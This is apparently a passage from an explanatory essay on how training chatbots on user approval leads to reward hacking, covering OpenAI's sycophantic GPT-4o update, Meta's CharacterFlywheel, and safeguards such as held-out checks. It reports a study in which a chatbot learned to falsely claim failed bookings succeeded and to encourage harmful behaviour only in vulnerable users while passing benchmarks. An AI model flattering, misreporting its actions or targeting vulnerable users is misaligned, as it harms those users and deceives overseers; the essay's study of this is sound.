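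Yudkowsky then supposes that Hibbard's recogniser agrees with Hibbard about every human face. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can get more smiles by fixing people's faces in a permanent grin. He thinks the machine in the 2004 version would fail similarly, by mass-producing things that resemble people saying "yes, that's happiness".

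Hibbard's reply reasonably answers the worry that a machine will mistake a drawing for a face. It doesn't answer the second argument, in which the machine recognizes every smile correctly but the smiles no longer have anything to do with happiness. Smiles had little connection with good events even in the taxi experiments, where nothing was trying to produce them. Neither man had experimental evidence about superintelligence, and there still isn't any. But developers have since trained chatbots to win people's approval, which makes it possible to test the more modest claim that a system can learn to produce approval without the things that approval usually indicates.

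### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thinks the ratings probably made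 the shift larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and its account doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

The checks before release failed partly because they relied on similar reactions. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, choices between answers and usage. If people approve of flattery, a test that measures approval will count flattery as an improvement. OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those it required before release measured sycophancy. The clearest warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.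 It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". It still considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, calls it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he doesn't think anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. His comment is quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's example is a thumbs-down and Lowe objects to using thumbs-up data. But complaints aren't a safe signal either, as the users who objected to justified refusals showed.

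Later experiments confirmed that people tend to reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes one study that used hypothetical exchanges and another in which participants talked to a live chatbot. In both, people rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than that of other answers. Random differences between ratings could easily hide a 9% advantage in a small sample, but it would stand out clearly in a large dataset, much as the hidden letters did after 25 ratings. The researchers also found that sycophantic answers could make people's judgement worse.

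### Harm aimed at a few users

The problem with the GPT-4o update was obvious enough for OpenAI to withdraw it within days. Five months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown how training on users' approval could produce behaviour that is much harder to notice. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on those ratings.

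In one setting, the chatbot tried to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved when the chatbot encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

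In these first tests, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy-style conversations with only 2% of users rewarding it. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while those of the other users implied that they made their own decisions. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and continued to give everyone else suitable advice. It could distinguish the two groups using the conversation itself, and the result also held when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

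Ratings from the other 98% of users couldn't correct how the chatbot treated the 2%, because they rated answers given to a different kind of person. WildReward's errors on refusals persisted for the same reason. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart gets the most approval by treating them differently, whereas one that gave everyone the same answer would have to compromise between them.

An average over all users hides this. If the chatbot encourages harm in every conversation with the 2% and in none of the others, its overall rate of harmful answers is only 2%. The average rating may also go up. Suppose 70% of ordinary users approve of its answers both before and after training, while approval among the vulnerable users rises from 30% to 90% because it now tells them what they want to hear. Overall approval then rises from 69.2% to 70.4%, which looks like a small improvement.

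Standard tests also missed the problem. Williams and colleagues tested the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users on existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and it scored about the same as before training. The benchmarks didn't contain the cues that triggered its bad behaviour. Another language model could recognise many of the harmful answers, but only in conversations like those used in training, and it was much less reliable when the manipulation was subtle.

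The study shows what this kind of training can do, but not how often real products are affected. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which harmful answers would earn approval. They argue that a small minority of real people reacting this way would be enough to produce the effect. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All the models tested are now old, but the incentive comes from the ratings rather than from a particular model. People can also give false feedback on purpose to teach a system behaviour that other users wouldn't want.

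Evidence from real users came the next year, first from the GPT-4o update and then from Meta's experiments on heart reactions. Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation and found that, among the ten most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A developer should look at these conversations separately because some of the people in them may be lonely or dependent, though the increase doesn't show that the chatbot harmed anyone. A breakdown by topic would still miss a vulnerable group whose members talk about the same things as everyone else.

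### Filtering and safety training

Williams and colleagues tested two ways of making such training safer. The first was to add examples from existing safety datasets to each round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations hardly decreased. The chatbot's benchmark scores did improve, so a developer who relied on them might have thought the problem was solved.

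The second approach was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved badly. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had removed the obvious way to avoid a bad rating, but the chatbot was still rewarded for avoiding one.

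### Slower updates and fresh data

A developer can also limit how far each round of training changes the chatbot. A reward model is most accurate on answers like those in its training data. If the chatbot's answers become too different from those, training can reinforce answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe such a case at Meta in *CharacterFlywheel*. They developed 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, aiming to increase how often and how much people used it. Before releasing a version, they measured how often a reward model scored its answers above the previous version's. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% on the measure based on users' conversations, compared with 50–65% for successful versions, but only 43.7% on the measure based on internal conversations. In the live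 test, the share of people using the chatbot barely changed, and the amount of use per user fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit, and engagement rose again. This is encouraging, but the limit is based mainly on one failure. The researchers also changed their data and annotator instructions after version 12, partly because that version used too many emojis, so the recovery may have had other causes.

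Slow updates give people time to notice a problem but, like tempered updating, they don't change the direction of the drift. *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, an informal post, raises the related worry that a model continually adjusted with weak feedback from all its users might come to treat whatever most people approve of as true.

Fresh data also helps because a reward model goes out of date as the chatbot and its conversations change. One of Meta's reward models, trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024, predicted 72.5% of the choices in the September batch but only 57.2% of those in the October batch. Adding the October data raised accuracy on that batch to 72.1%. In a live comparison, people used the chatbot 10.6% more when it was trained on prompts from its latest version than when it was trained on prompts from older versions.

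A system can avoid an outdated reward model by learning directly from reactions to its current choices. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two approaches in a video recommender. Learning from users' reactions raised watch time by 0.610% and video views by 0.647%, compared with 0.537% and 0.505% with a reward model. The researchers argue that real reactions are harder to exploit because they reflect what users actually prefer. Using real reactions removes the reward model's mistakes, but a person may still watch a video to the end and regret it. The test would count that as a success because it measured watch time and views.

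### Separate checks and delayed ratings

To find out whether a high score was luck, a developer needs ratings that weren't used to choose the winner. In the example with 100 equally good arrangements, the robot's favourite averaged 7.5, but a new set of reactions to it would average 5, so the extra 2.5 points were luck. If the favourite is one of the arrangements with hidden letters, the owner's new reactions will average 6 again, because she still hasn't looked in the drawer. In that case, the developer needs ratings from someone who has looked there.

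The trial of GPT-4o was a poor check for the same reason, even though it used new ratings from new people. But for version 12 of Meta's chatbot, the two measures differed enough to serve as a warning. Nie and colleagues also use one reward model to guide reinforcement learning and evaluate the result with a second, which compares two answers directly. This can expose mistakes peculiar to the first model. But both models learn from annotators' preferences, so if the annotators like flattery, both will probably score it highly.

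The separate judgements have to be reliable enough to show a difference. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers. When they tested a reward model against one randomly chosen annotator per pair, its accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training, so training seemed to have had no effect. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. Using only unanimous pairs makes the test less noisy, but it leaves out the questions on which people disagree, and three people can still make the same mistake.

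A test also becomes less useful each time a developer uses it to choose between versions. If 20 equally good versions take a test whose random error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. This happens even if the developer never trained on the test, because picking the highest score favours versions that got lucky. The developer can avoid this by keeping a final set of judgements and using it only after making the choice.

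Delayed ratings could help when people discover a mistake only later. A traveller may thank a chatbot for booking a flight, but she won't after she is turned away at the airport because the booking doesn't exist. Williams and colleagues list short-sighted ratings among the reasons for harmful behaviour, but they didn't test whether later ratings would prevent it. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether a user returns, can be much harder to predict from individual answers. A person may come back because of one good answer, a hundred average ones or a friend's recommendation.

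Waiting also reduces the number of ratings and makes it harder to tell which actions a rating reflects. If the robot asked its owner about her living room at the end of the month, she might have missed a payment and found her letters in the drawer. But she might have forgotten which evenings she was pleased with the room, and the robot would need a record of when it moved the letters to know which arrangements to stop using.
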